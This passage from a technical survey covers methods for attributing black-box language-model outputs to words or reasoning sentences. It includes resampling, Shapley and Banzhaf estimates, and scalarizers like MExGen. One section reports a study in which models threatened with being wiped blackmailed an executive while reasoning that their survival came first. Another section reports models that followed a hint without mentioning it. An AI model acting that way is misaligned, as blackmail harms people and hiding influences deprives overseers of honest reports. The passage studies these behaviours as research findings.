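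This result depends on treating "present" and "absent" as interchangeable, which isn't always what we want for words. We usually want an explanation to show what the presence of a word did, and Datta and colleagues note that additivity is possible for questions about a particular value of a feature. The absolute value in χ also removes the direction of the effect. At a threshold of 0.7, "slow" has a χ of 1/4 and a Banzhaf value of −1/4. A word such as "not" may turn some copies positive and others negative, so its Banzhaf value could be near zero while χ is large. Both measures are worth reporting, since they use the same model calls.

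Datta and colleagues also prove that χ ranks a linear classifier's features by the absolute size of their weights if the inputs vary continuously between 0 and 1. Only a weaker version holds for words, because they are either present or absent. Words with different weights can get the same score, as those with weights 2.5 and 2 do in the example.

As a demonstration, they collected 32,451 Google ads with 1,200 simulated browser users that differed in gender, age and language. They replaced the label with the number of times each ad appeared. The largest influence on any single ad was 0.167, for language on a Spanish-language ad. The average influence of language over all ads was 0.033. They call the results illustrative, since it is unsurprising that Google shows Spanish ads to Spanish speakers.

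### How many copies it takes

Calculating a word's exact Banzhaf value requires testing every subset of the words in the sentence. Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald calculated these values for words in Yelp reviews in *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (2024), coding a sentiment classifier's output as 1 for positive and 0 for neutral or negative. A 10-word sentence took 700 seconds and an 11-word sentence took 1,301. If the time keeps doubling with each added word, a 20-word sentence would take about eight days.

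Randolph and colleagues reduced the time for 10 words to 5.8 seconds by following the sentence's grammatical structure. Their method treats each phrase as a vote among its parts, and the result counts as a vote in the larger phrase that contains it. This assumes that a phrase affects the sentence only through its own label. They give a counterexample, "no one with half a brain would think this food is bad", which is positive although both halves are negative. They report that such sentences were rare in their data but give no count.

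Random sampling works without this assumption. To estimate the score of one word, we draw a random subset of the other words, run the model with and without the word, and record whether the label changes. If the true share of changes is q and we want a 95% margin of error of e, we need about

N = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / e²

pairs. For q = 0.5 and e = 0.05, this gives 384 pairs, or 768 model calls. If a word can change the label in both directions, the worst case is four times as many. These figures assume that the model always gives the same label to the same copy, since a model that samples its answers adds noise of its own.

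In longer texts, each word tends to be pivotal less often, so the margin has to be smaller. Randolph and colleagues give the formula for n voters with equal weight under majority rule, where each has a Banzhaf value of

C(n − 1, k) / 2^(n−1), with k = (n − 1)/2 rounded down

Each word's score is 0.5 with 3 voting words, 0.25 with 11 and 0.08 with 101. A margin of error of 0.05 is too wide for a score of 0.08. Reducing the margin to 0.02 takes about 700 pairs of model calls per word, or about 142,000 calls for all 101 words.

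The same set of random copies can be used to score every word. For each word, we can compare the share of positive labels among copies with and without it, which takes about 9,500 calls in total for the same margin. Regression takes only about 3,500 calls because it accounts for the effects of the other words, which would otherwise add noise. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses regression to estimate Banzhaf values and proves that the number of copies has to grow only slightly faster than the number of parts.

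Separate pairs are better for measuring a single word that rarely changes the label, because the two copies differ only in that word. But any method will miss a change that it doesn't sample. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which assigns values to training examples rather than words, proves that any method needs a number of samples at least proportional to 1/e. The proof compares a part that never changes a 0/1 outcome with one that changes it in a small share of subsets. If a word changes the label in 1% of subsets, 100 random pairs have a 37% chance of missing every change.

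### Explaining the text or its fragments

Uniform masks remove half the words on average. In a text of 20 words, 96% of masks remove 6 to 14 words, so almost none of the copies resemble the original. One can object that the scores then explain how the model labels fragments, which may have little to do with how it labeled the full text. Hase and colleagues' concern about inputs unlike the training data applies especially strongly here.

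Labels make the problem harder to notice. Suppose a model answers "positive" for an 11-word review whenever at least six words remain, and "unclear" otherwise, regardless of what the words are. This is a majority vote in which every word counts equally, so each word gets a Banzhaf value of 0.25. These scores reflect only the length of the text, but they look like evidence that every word contributed to the label.

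LIME uses proximity weights to reduce the influence of distant copies. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose how quickly the weights should fall with distance, and in one of their examples the score for "came" changes from negative to positive when they fall more slowly. Hard labels add a further difficulty, because the only copies with a different label may be far from the original, as they were when LIME gave "slow" a small positive score.

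A more transparent solution is to keep each word with a probability p above 1/2. Marichal and Mathonet show that the matching regression gives a weighted Banzhaf value, which is the average effect of adding a word when each other word is kept with probability p. At p = 1/2 this is the ordinary Banzhaf value, and as p approaches 1 it approaches the leave-one-out score. At p = 0.9, a copy of a 20-word text loses two words on average.

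Redundant words are harder to detect when fewer words are removed. If any one of k words is enough for the label, removing one changes the label only when the other k − 1 are already missing. Its score is therefore (1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the probability of keeping each word. With three such words, the score falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.9, where about 300 pairs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

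One can also set a strict limit on the number of words removed. A text of 20 words has 211 copies with at most two words missing, which is few enough to try them all. This finds every pair like "great" and "moving", where the label changes only if both words are removed. Allowing three missing words raises the number of copies to 1,351. Responsibility scores, which Bertossi (2021) surveys in *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, use the size of the smallest such group instead of averaging.

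No single value of p, the probability of keeping each word, is correct, so it helps to compare several. When either "great" or "moving" is enough for the label, each word's score is 1 − p, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. When both words are necessary, each word's score is p, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The two cases give the same scores under uniform masks (p = 0.5), but we can distinguish them by using a second set of copies with fewer words removed.

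## Can a graded score be recovered by asking the model many times?

When a language model samples its answers, the share of calls that return a given answer approaches the probability of that answer. With text-only access, we can therefore estimate the probabilities that leave-one-out needs. We ask for n answers to the original text x and n answers to the text without word i, then subtract the frequencies:

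a(i) = share of "positive" answers to x − share of "positive" answers to x without i

Suppose the three-word classifier samples its label at temperature 1. It then calls the full review "positive" in 95.3% of calls, and the review without "great" in 62.2%. How far chance can move the estimated difference depends on its standard error. If p and q are the two probabilities, this is

SE = √([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n)

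and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × SE. With 50 samples per input the margin for "great" is 0.15, so the true difference of 0.33 stands out clearly. For "slow", the probabilities are 0.953 and 0.971. The difference is only 0.018 and the margin is 0.075, so 50 samples tell us almost nothing. In nearly a quarter of such experiments, the estimate would even have the wrong sign. It takes about 860 samples per input to bring the margin down to 0.018.

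Even then, we would detect "slow" only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true difference as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,760 samples per input.

Testing many words also increases the number of samples needed for each input. At the usual 5% level, each word that has no effect still has a 5% chance of seeming to have one, so 20 such words produce one false finding on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of words tested. For 20 words, the level becomes 0.25%, and a difference has to exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. The table gives approximate sample sizes per input. Its last column assumes the same word effects in a 20-word text.

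| Word removed | Change in probability | 50% chance of detection | 80% chance | 80% chance, 20 words tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | −0.330 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| moving | −0.222 | 20 | 40 | 75 |
| slow | +0.018 | 860 | 1,760 | 3,350 |

Fifty samples per input are still enough for "great" after the correction. In a 20-word text, which requires 21 inputs, finding an effect as small as that of "slow" would take about 70,000 calls. Repeated sampling is therefore practical for finding the few words with large effects, but rarely for ranking the rest.

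Rare answers cause a further problem for scores based on logarithms. Fifty answers to the full review include two or three "negative" ones on average, but 9% of experiments produce none. The estimated probability of "negative" is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so a log-probability score can't be used without some adjustment.

It can be better to use the calls to test more perturbations than to repeat a few. If we remove words at random and fit a regression, as in LIME, one sampled answer per copy is enough, because the regression averages out the noise in the answers along with the differences between copies. The scores then approach the Banzhaf values of the probabilities (0.417, 0.319 and −0.075), not those of the hard labels, which had "great" and "moving" tied. This method needs about 420 calls for an even chance of detecting "slow", compared with 1,720 for the two sets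 of 860. The effect is easier to detect because "slow" matters more in shortened reviews, so the result may not hold for the full text.

### Comparing whole answers

Counting works when there are only a few possible answers. Two sampled paragraphs of legal advice will almost never be identical, so every text would have a frequency of one. Rauba and colleagues deal with this in distribution-based sensitivity analysis (DBSA), which compares two collections of answers by their meaning. For each word in the prompt, the procedure is as follows:

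1. Replace the word with a close neighbour. In theory this is the nearest word in an embedding space, where words with similar meanings lie close together. In practice the researchers asked GPT-4 for synonyms, which they found worked better than an older word-embedding model. "Defendant", for example, becomes "accused", "respondent" or "litigant".
2. Sample 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to the changed one, at temperature 1.
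3. Convert each answer into a list of numbers with an OpenAI embedding model, and measure the cosine distance between answers.
4. Calculate the energy distance between the two collections, E = 2A − B − C. Here A is the average distance between an original answer and a new one, B the average distance among the original answers, and C the average distance among the new ones.
5. Mix the 80 answers, divide them at random into two groups of 40 and recalculate E. After 500 repetitions, the p-value is the share of random divisions with an E at least as large as the real one.

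The word's score is its average E over all synonyms, and over all positions if the word occurs more than once.

For the three-word classifier, if identical labels have a distance of 0 and different labels a distance of 1, the energy distance is E = 2(p − q)². Deleting "great" gives 0.218 and deleting "slow" gives 0.0007. Squaring the difference in probabilities removes its sign and makes small effects look much smaller, so "great" scores over 300 times as much as "slow", although deleting it changes the probability only 18 times as much.

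E also tends to be positive even when the two collections come from the same distribution, because B and C include the zero distance of each answer to itself. With 40 answers in each collection, this adds about 0.004 to the expected score for the comparison with "slow", more than five times the true value. The p-value is therefore needed to judge whether a positive E reflects a real difference.

However, the paper also averages the p-values over the synonyms. If one synonym changed the answers with a p-value of 0.001 and two others gave 0.4 and 0.5, the average would be 0.30 and the word would appear to have no effect. DBSA also makes no correction for the number of words tested. With 500 random divisions, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.002, which is barely small enough to pass a corrected test of 20 words. Using more divisions would require no extra model calls, but generating the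 answers takes many. A prompt with 50 different words and three synonyms for each requires 6,040 answers, even if the 40 original answers are reused.

A larger reservation is that DBSA replaces words with synonyms. Replacing "great" with "excellent" should hardly affect a review's rating, so "great" could score near zero even though it is the strongest word in the text. DBSA shows how much the answer depends on the choice between similar words, which is useful if the exact wording of a contract matters, or if changing a person's name should make no difference. It doesn't show how the answer would change if the word were removed. The scores also depend on how close the available synonyms are to the original word. The paper's formal definition divides the change in output by the size of the change in the word, but the algorithm omits this step.

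The evidence for the method consists mostly of examples. In a prompt about a software contract, the answers depended strongly on "agreement" and "California" and little on "product" and "governed". Rauba and colleagues took this as a sign that the model focused on the right terms. In a medical prompt, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, and they concluded that the model was stable. With averaged p-values and 40 answers per input, that result could equally mean that the test was too weak to detect an effect.

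Three distance measures between embeddings produced similar rankings, as did three ways of comparing the two collections. The number of answers matters more. The correlation between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's word rankings fluctuated with few samples and stabilized at a low level with more. It was only 0.14 on the medical prompt, and the highest correlation among seven models was 0.44. The researchers attribute this to real differences between models. Running the same model twice and comparing its rankings would help test that explanation, since noise would also lower the correlations.

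### Shapley values from sampled answers

Leave-one-out and DBSA change one part at a time, but Shapley values require an output for every subset of parts. Their guarantees also assume that each subset has one fixed value. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine what happens if the model samples a new answer each time the formula requires one. They score each answer by its similarity to the answer for the full prompt, but the argument applies to any numeric score, including a label coded as 0 or 1.

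Efficiency, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, fails. It requires the scores to sum to the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty input. With two words, "great" and "moving", the formulas are

φ(great) = ½[v(great) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(moving)]

φ(moving) = ½[v(moving) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(great)]

The term v(great) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it normally cancels. If the model answers "positive" to "great" the first time and "negative" the second, the scores sum to half a point more than they should.

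Naudot and colleagues say that symmetry (equal scores for parts with equal effects) and the dummy property are also preserved, but only when the sampled values show equal effects or no effect. If a word leaves every probability unchanged, the sampled answers with and without it will still differ by chance, so its score will usually not be zero. In practice, all three guarantees fail for a single set of draws. They do hold on average over many runs, because the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts, so the average score is the Shapley value of the average outputs.

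Their remedy is to store the first answer for each subset and reuse it whenever that subset comes up again. The formula then uses fixed values, so all the properties hold exactly for them. Caching also reduces the number of calls from n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten parts.

The cached scores are exact Shapley values, but for only one random set of answers. In the three-word example, the scores should sum to 0.684, the difference in probability they are supposed to divide up. With one sampled label per subset, they instead sum to 1 in 70% of runs, to 0 in 29% and to −1 in 1%. "Slow" should score −0.067, but its score has a standard deviation of 0.26 across runs, so it will often be positive.

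Caching doesn't reduce this variation. Each subset occurs only once in the formula for any single word, so that word's score is equally noisy with or without a cache. Caching only makes the errors of different words consistent with each other. The scores then add up exactly, and a user can't tell from them that another run would give different ones. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching may make the model seem less random than it is.

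Repeated sampling has been presented as an alternative to caching that reduces noise but doesn't restore efficiency. The two methods can be combined by drawing many answers per subset, averaging them and caching the average. With 100 answers for each of the eight subsets, the standard deviation of the score for "slow" falls to 0.026 and the scores add up exactly.

One proposal for longer inputs is to calculate Shapley values within a sliding window of a few neighbouring parts, always keeping everything outside the window. A window of one part gives leave-one-out scores, and a window covering the whole input gives ordinary Shapley values. With a window of two words and the true probabilities, the words in "great, moving, slow" get scores of 0.439, 0.259 and −0.052. These sum to 0.646 instead of 0.684, and they would change if the words were reordered.

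Naudot and colleagues tested these methods on gpt-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2. Each prompt listed four to ten symptoms and asked for the most likely disease, and each method scored the symptoms. The researchers compared these scores with uncached Shapley values. Cached Shapley values agreed most consistently, agreement for leave-one-out fluctuated with the number of symptoms, and a window of three fell between the two. Running time grew exponentially for the cached and uncached Shapley methods and roughly linearly for the other two.

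The comparison uses uncached Shapley values as its gold standard, although they are a single noisy draw. High agreement therefore shows only that the noise was small at this low temperature or that the similarity measure was insensitive to it, not how close any method came to the scores from averaging many answers.

### Why temperature 0 does not solve the problem

Setting the temperature to 0 should reduce the sampling to one call per input, but that call returns only a hard label, so leave-one-out again gives "great", "moving" and "slow" a score of zero each. Lowering the temperature only part of the way also makes a word's effect harder to detect. At T = 0.5, the probability of "positive" is 0.998 for the full review and 0.999 without "slow". An even chance of detecting that difference takes about 5,300 samples per input instead of 860.

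Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers either. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post, the AI company Thinking Machines describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

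The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order changes with the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, and a user can't control how many other people are sending requests. A common explanation is instead that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines point out that the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time.

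Someone who runs the model on their own server can remove this variation with software that keeps the order of additions the same. With this software, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the faster of two versions took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds without the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, another program for running language models. Over 50 trials, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in one test, while its deterministic mode produced a single output in every test.

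At temperature 0, rounding errors change the model's choice only when tokens are nearly tied. The frequencies of the answers therefore depend more on server traffic than on the model's probabilities, and they are not a sample from its distribution. For example, the split of 992 to 8 doesn't mean that "Queens" had a probability of 99.2%.

Anyone using leave-one-out at temperature 0 should first send the original prompt several times to see how often the answer changes without any perturbation. They should also alternate between original and perturbed prompts so that busy periods on the server affect both equally.

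### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer A to a prompt x is then an average over all the chains the model could write:

p(A | x) = sum over chains c of p(c | x) × p(A | x, c)

Reading the answer's token probability after a single chain isn't enough, even if the interface returns it. Suppose 70% of chains conclude that a review is positive, and the model writes "positive" with probability 0.99 after those chains and 0.01 after the others. The true probability of "positive" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, but a single chain gives either 0.99 or 0.01. The model has usually made the decision by the time it writes its answer, so the token probability is nearly a hard label. Each perturbed prompt also needs its own new chains, because the original chain may repeat the information in a deleted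 word.

The same idea can explain the reasoning itself, by scoring each sentence in the chain. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) go back to just before a sentence and have the model write a different one and everything that follows. They do this 100 times and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence.

Their measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(a) is the share of answer a without the sentence and Q(a) its share with the sentence, then

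importance = sum over answers a of P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a))

For example, if a sentence raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 80%, and all wrong answers are the same, its importance is 0.58. A replacement that means the same as the original sentence gives no information about the original's importance. The researchers therefore count only replacements whose embeddings have a cosine similarity to the original below 0.8, the median in their data.

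The study used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. From 1,000 mathematics problems, it selected ten that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect reasoning chain for each. Chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so explaining every sentence of an average chain takes about 14,400 continuations, or 100 per sentence. Leave-one-out on a 20-word prompt, with 50 chains of that length per input, would take 4.4 million tokens.

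Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps influenced the answer most, more than those that carried out calculations. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, had suggested the opposite. The two tests disagree because a calculation can be necessary for the answer and still be predictable once the model has settled on a plan.

In one case the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by counting four binary digits for each of the five symbols, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. The expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer right after this sentence didn't reveal its importance, because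 the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern on the same problems. Scores based on blocking the model's attention to a sentence correlated positively with the resampling scores in 19 of 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates are unreliable if fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements differ in meaning from the original sentence. The choice of problems also suited the method, because resampling shows no effect for any sentence if a model always gives the same answer. The method also needs a model that can continue from a half-finished chain, which rules out services that hide the reasoning.

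### When a removed step comes back

If a sentence is removed, the model may write the same idea a few lines later, which makes the sentence seem unimportant even if the idea was essential. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure a sentence's resilience, the number of times they must resample before its content stops reappearing. They then calculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears anywhere.

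They applied this to a scenario in which a company's AI system reads emails saying that it will be wiped at 5 pm and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Four open models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their reasoning included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers drew 100 continuations at every sentence of 20 such reasoning chains per model. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four interventions and had a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more.

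The method itself partly produces the result for the plans. It keeps only the continuations that never mention a similar plan, and a chain that ends without blackmail for some other reason is more likely to meet that condition. The method may therefore attribute an outcome to the plan that the plan didn't cause. This selection should make effects look larger, so the near-zero values for self-preservation are more convincing than the result for the plans.

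Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into a chain had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Inserting sentences from other chains had little effect too. When the model wrote a sentence with the same meaning at that point, the rate fell much further, in some cases to zero. An artificial edit may therefore have a small effect simply because the inserted text doesn't fit the chain.

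A further experiment shows why scores for single sentences can miss an influence altogether. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 reasoning chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the prompt and let the model continue from longer and longer parts of each chain. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible.

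They say the main limitation is the amount of computation required, and one of their experiments suggests a way to reduce it. To study how a model judged CVs, they generated 500 chains for each CV and candidate name, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. The averages show which kinds of statement tend to matter, but not the effect of a particular sentence in one chain.

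According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), earlier resampling research found that much of the apparent jumping in answer probabilities between tokens is sampling noise. *Forking Fast* (2026) aims to reduce the number of samples needed, because this noise falls only with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many. With enough samples, the distribution of answers changes smoothly along most of a chain and jumps at a few points. The method looks for those jumps and pools samples from neighbouring positions between them, so each position needs fewer of its own. It has to locate the jumps correctly, because pooling across one would blur the change it is meant to detect.

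*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids resampling because it requires too much computation. Its method, AttriCoT, keeps the chain as the model wrote it and estimates how each step affected the later ones. This differs from measuring a step's effect on the final answer, because a step can strongly influence the wording of the next one without changing the answer. The paper also argues that resampling gives no scores between individual steps, but Bogdan and colleagues did calculate some. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, one planning sentence raised the probability of a later one by 0.39.

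*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found tasks where cutting the chain of reasoning short left the distribution of answers essentially unchanged. On such tasks, one could first check on a few perturbed prompts that shortened and full chains give the same answer frequencies, then use shortened chains to estimate the effect of a word in the prompt, which would save most of the tokens.

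## Can the text of the answer be turned into a score?

Counting sampled answers takes many calls because each answer is recorded only as matching the original or not. A measure of how much the text changed uses more of the information in each answer. If removing one sentence from a news article changes a detail of its summary, and removing another changes the summary's whole subject, this measure can rank the two sentences after one call each.

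A function that turns a generated text into a number is a scalarizer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, built a method called MExGen around such functions. The model first answers the full input x, which gives the original answer y. It then writes a new answer for every perturbed input, and the scalarizer S measures how close each new answer is to y. Leave-one-out becomes

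a(i) = S(answer to x, y) − S(answer to x without i, y)

Unlike teacher forcing, this lets the model write a new answer each time, so it works with text-only access.

In MExGen's introductory example, the question is where Beyoncé was born, and the original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". Without the sentence about Houston, the model's answer becomes "Not in the context", which scores 0.01. Without the words "and raised", it becomes "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4. This second answer is still correct, so the scalarizer's score indicates a large change where a reader who only wanted the birthplace would see none.

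### Five ways to compare two answers

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare five scalarizers that need only text:

- **Sim** is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers.
- **BERT** uses BERTScore, which gives every token its own embedding, matches the tokens of one answer to those of the other, and scores the quality of the matches.
- **BART** uses BARTScore, the average log-probability that a second language model assigns to the tokens of the original answer after reading the new one.
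- **SUMM** reconstructs what the SHAP library does when a model returns only text. It is nearly the same as BART, with a summarization model as the second model.
- **Log NLI** uses a model trained on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text follows from another. The score is the log odds that the two answers entail each other.

All five rely on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so querying the large model still takes most of the computation. Sim needs the least computation and Log NLI the most, because Log NLI checks entailment in both directions.

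TokenSHAP (Goldshmidt and Horovicz, 2024) uses the same idea to estimate Shapley values for the tokens of a prompt. It samples subsets of the tokens and scores the model's answer to each subset by its similarity to the original answer.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance instead of a similarity. Word Mover's Distance, a type of Wasserstein distance, gives every word in a text equal weight and calculates the least movement of weight needed to turn one text into the other. Moving weight between words with similar meanings adds little to the distance. gSMILE edits the prompt many times and fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but the model predicts the distance between the new and original answers instead of a class probability. Edited prompts closer in meaning to the original get larger weights in the fit.

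Dehghani and colleagues tested gSMILE on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1. They report reliable attributions, with the highest fidelity for Claude 2.1 and the highest consistency for GPT-3.5. None of these models is recent, and ranking them does not show whether the distance measures the right thing.

### Similar words, opposite meaning

Suppose the original answer is "The drug is safe". The table compares it with three possible new answers. Word overlap is the cosine similarity of the word counts, so identical texts score 1. Word Mover's Distance is 0 for identical texts. To calculate it, we assume a distance of 0.5 between near-synonyms and 1 between all other pairs of different words.

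| New answer | Word overlap | Word Mover's Distance | Follows from the original? | Implies the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is not safe | 0.89 | 0.20 | no | no |
| The medicine is harmless | 0.50 | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| The drug is safe for adults | 0.82 | 0.33 | yes | no |

Both word-based measures rate the reversed answer as the closest of the three. A part of the prompt that turns "safe" into "not safe" would therefore get a lower score than a part that only affects the choice of words. The problem is worse for longer answers, because adding "not" to a 50-word answer moves only about 2% of the weight.

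Embeddings work better for "harmless" because they place related words close together. They are less reliable for "not safe", which shares its topic and almost all its words with the original. BERTScore has a similar weakness, since "not" adds one poor match to four good ones. But its token embeddings depend on context, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues took theirs from a model trained on entailment, so their version may be more sensitive to negation than a standard one.

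In BARTScore, the reversal lowers the probability of only one token. Given "The drug is not safe", the second model assigns a high probability to "not" after "The drug is", and therefore a low one to "safe". If the probability of "safe" is 0.02 and every other token has 0.9, the average log-probability is −1.06 for a four-token answer. For a 40-token answer with one such reversal, it is −0.20, close to the −0.11 of an answer without one.

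Entailment suits this case best. Suppose the inference model gives probabilities of 0.01 in both directions for "not safe", 0.95 in both for "harmless", and 0.95 and 0.05 for "safe for adults". MExGen takes the geometric mean of the two directions and converts it to log odds, which gives −4.6, 2.9 and −1.3. These scores rank the answers as a reader would, with "harmless" closest to the original, then "safe for adults", then "not safe". If MExGen checked only whether the new answer follows from the original, it would treat "safe for adults" as unchanged, although that answer drops the claim about everyone else.

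Entailment can also miss differences between answers. An answer that contradicts the original and one that changes the subject can score alike, because neither entails the original, and a change of tone or length may not affect the score at all. BERTScore and BARTScore respond to wording, so they are better for explaining why an answer was so curt, while entailment is better for explaining why the model called a drug safe. Embedding similarity is adequate for finding the parts of a prompt that determine the topic.

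### Long inputs

The scalarizer turns the output into a score, but a long article still has too many words to remove one by one. MExGen therefore scores whole sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores the text again. AttriBoT takes a similar approach, starting with paragraphs.

For an article of 40 sentences with 20 words each, word-by-word leave-one-out takes 801 calls, while scoring whole sentences takes 41. Splitting three of those sentences into words then gives 97 parts, so the total is at most 138 calls.

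The saving depends on the sentence scores being right. To save calls on its larger models, MExGen used only leave-one-out at the sentence level. If two sentences contain the same fact, removing either one may barely change the answer, so both may score too low to be split further.

The finer level offers three algorithms: leave-one-out, L-SHAP and C-LIME. L-SHAP calculates a local version of the Shapley value, in which only a part's near neighbours may be missing along with it. C-LIME modifies LIME to use about five or ten copies per part instead of thousands, and to remove at most two or three parts at once, whereas LIME may remove nearly all of them.

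C-LIME also replaces LIME's proximity weights. It gives each number of removed parts the same total weight, split equally among the copies with that many parts missing. With ten parts, there are 10 ways to remove one and 45 ways to remove two, so a copy with one part missing counts 4.5 times as much as a copy with two missing.

The limit keeps the copies close to the original text but makes redundancy harder to find. Fifty phrases form 1,225 pairs. If 50 of 250 copies each omit one phrase and the other 200 each omit a different pair, the copies cover only 16% of the pairs, and any given redundant pair will probably not be among them.

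### How well text replaces probabilities

To see how much information a scalarizer loses, Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained models whose log-probabilities they could read, then compared the scores. The table shows how well each text-only scalarizer agrees with the log-probability of the original answer when using C-LIME. The models are DistilBART (306 million parameters) for XSUM, a set of news articles to summarize in one sentence, and Flan-T5-Large (770 million parameters) for SQuAD.

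| Scalarizer | XSUM, rank correlation | XSUM, cosine similarity | SQuAD, rank correlation | SQuAD, cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log NLI | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Sim | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| SUMM | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| BART | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

The rank correlations are modest, especially on SQuAD, where the cosine similarities are high. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest scores, while rank correlation weights every part equally. The scores from text and from probabilities are therefore probably similar for the few words that determine the answer, but rank the rest differently.

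Text-only scalarizers agree much more with each other than with the log-probabilities. On XSUM, the rank correlation is 0.91 between BERT and Sim and 0.75 between BERT and SUMM. One reason may be that the models used greedy decoding. If removing a phrase leaves the answer unchanged, every text-only scalarizer scores the phrase zero, even if the answer has become much less likely.

A scalarizer can therefore grade only the changes that appear in the text. This limitation matters little for a long summary, which can change in many small ways, but it matters a great deal for a classifier. If the answer is always "positive" or "negative", S takes only two values, just as with hard labels.

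Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities where they are available, because explanations based on them performed well under every measure they tried. Among the scores that don't require log-probabilities, they found that BERTScore came closest to them.

### When the score marks its own work

The main evaluation of MExGen removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest, up to 20% of the tokens, and plots how far the new answer departs from the original. A larger area under this curve means the explanation found parts with more influence. The evaluation compares MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which received at least as many model calls.

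| Data | Model | Score | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | log-probability | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | SUMM | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | SUMM | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | log-probability | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | SUMM | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
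| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | SUMM | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | log-probability | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | SUMM | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen beats PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. Its plain leave-one-out version does nearly as well as its other versions, which suggests that most of the advantage comes from dividing the text into sensible units and splitting only the important ones. But C-LIME clearly beat ordinary LIME, with the same units and number of calls, in the one setting where the researchers could run both.

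The evaluation is circular because each row uses the same score, listed in the "Score" column, to produce the explanations and to judge them. Suppose SUMM barely changes when a summary goes from "safe" to "not safe". The explanation will then rate the sentence responsible as unimportant, and the evaluation won't penalise the mistake, because removing that sentence barely changes SUMM. The results are evidence that MExGen is good at finding what moves a given score, but not that the score captures what a reader cares about.

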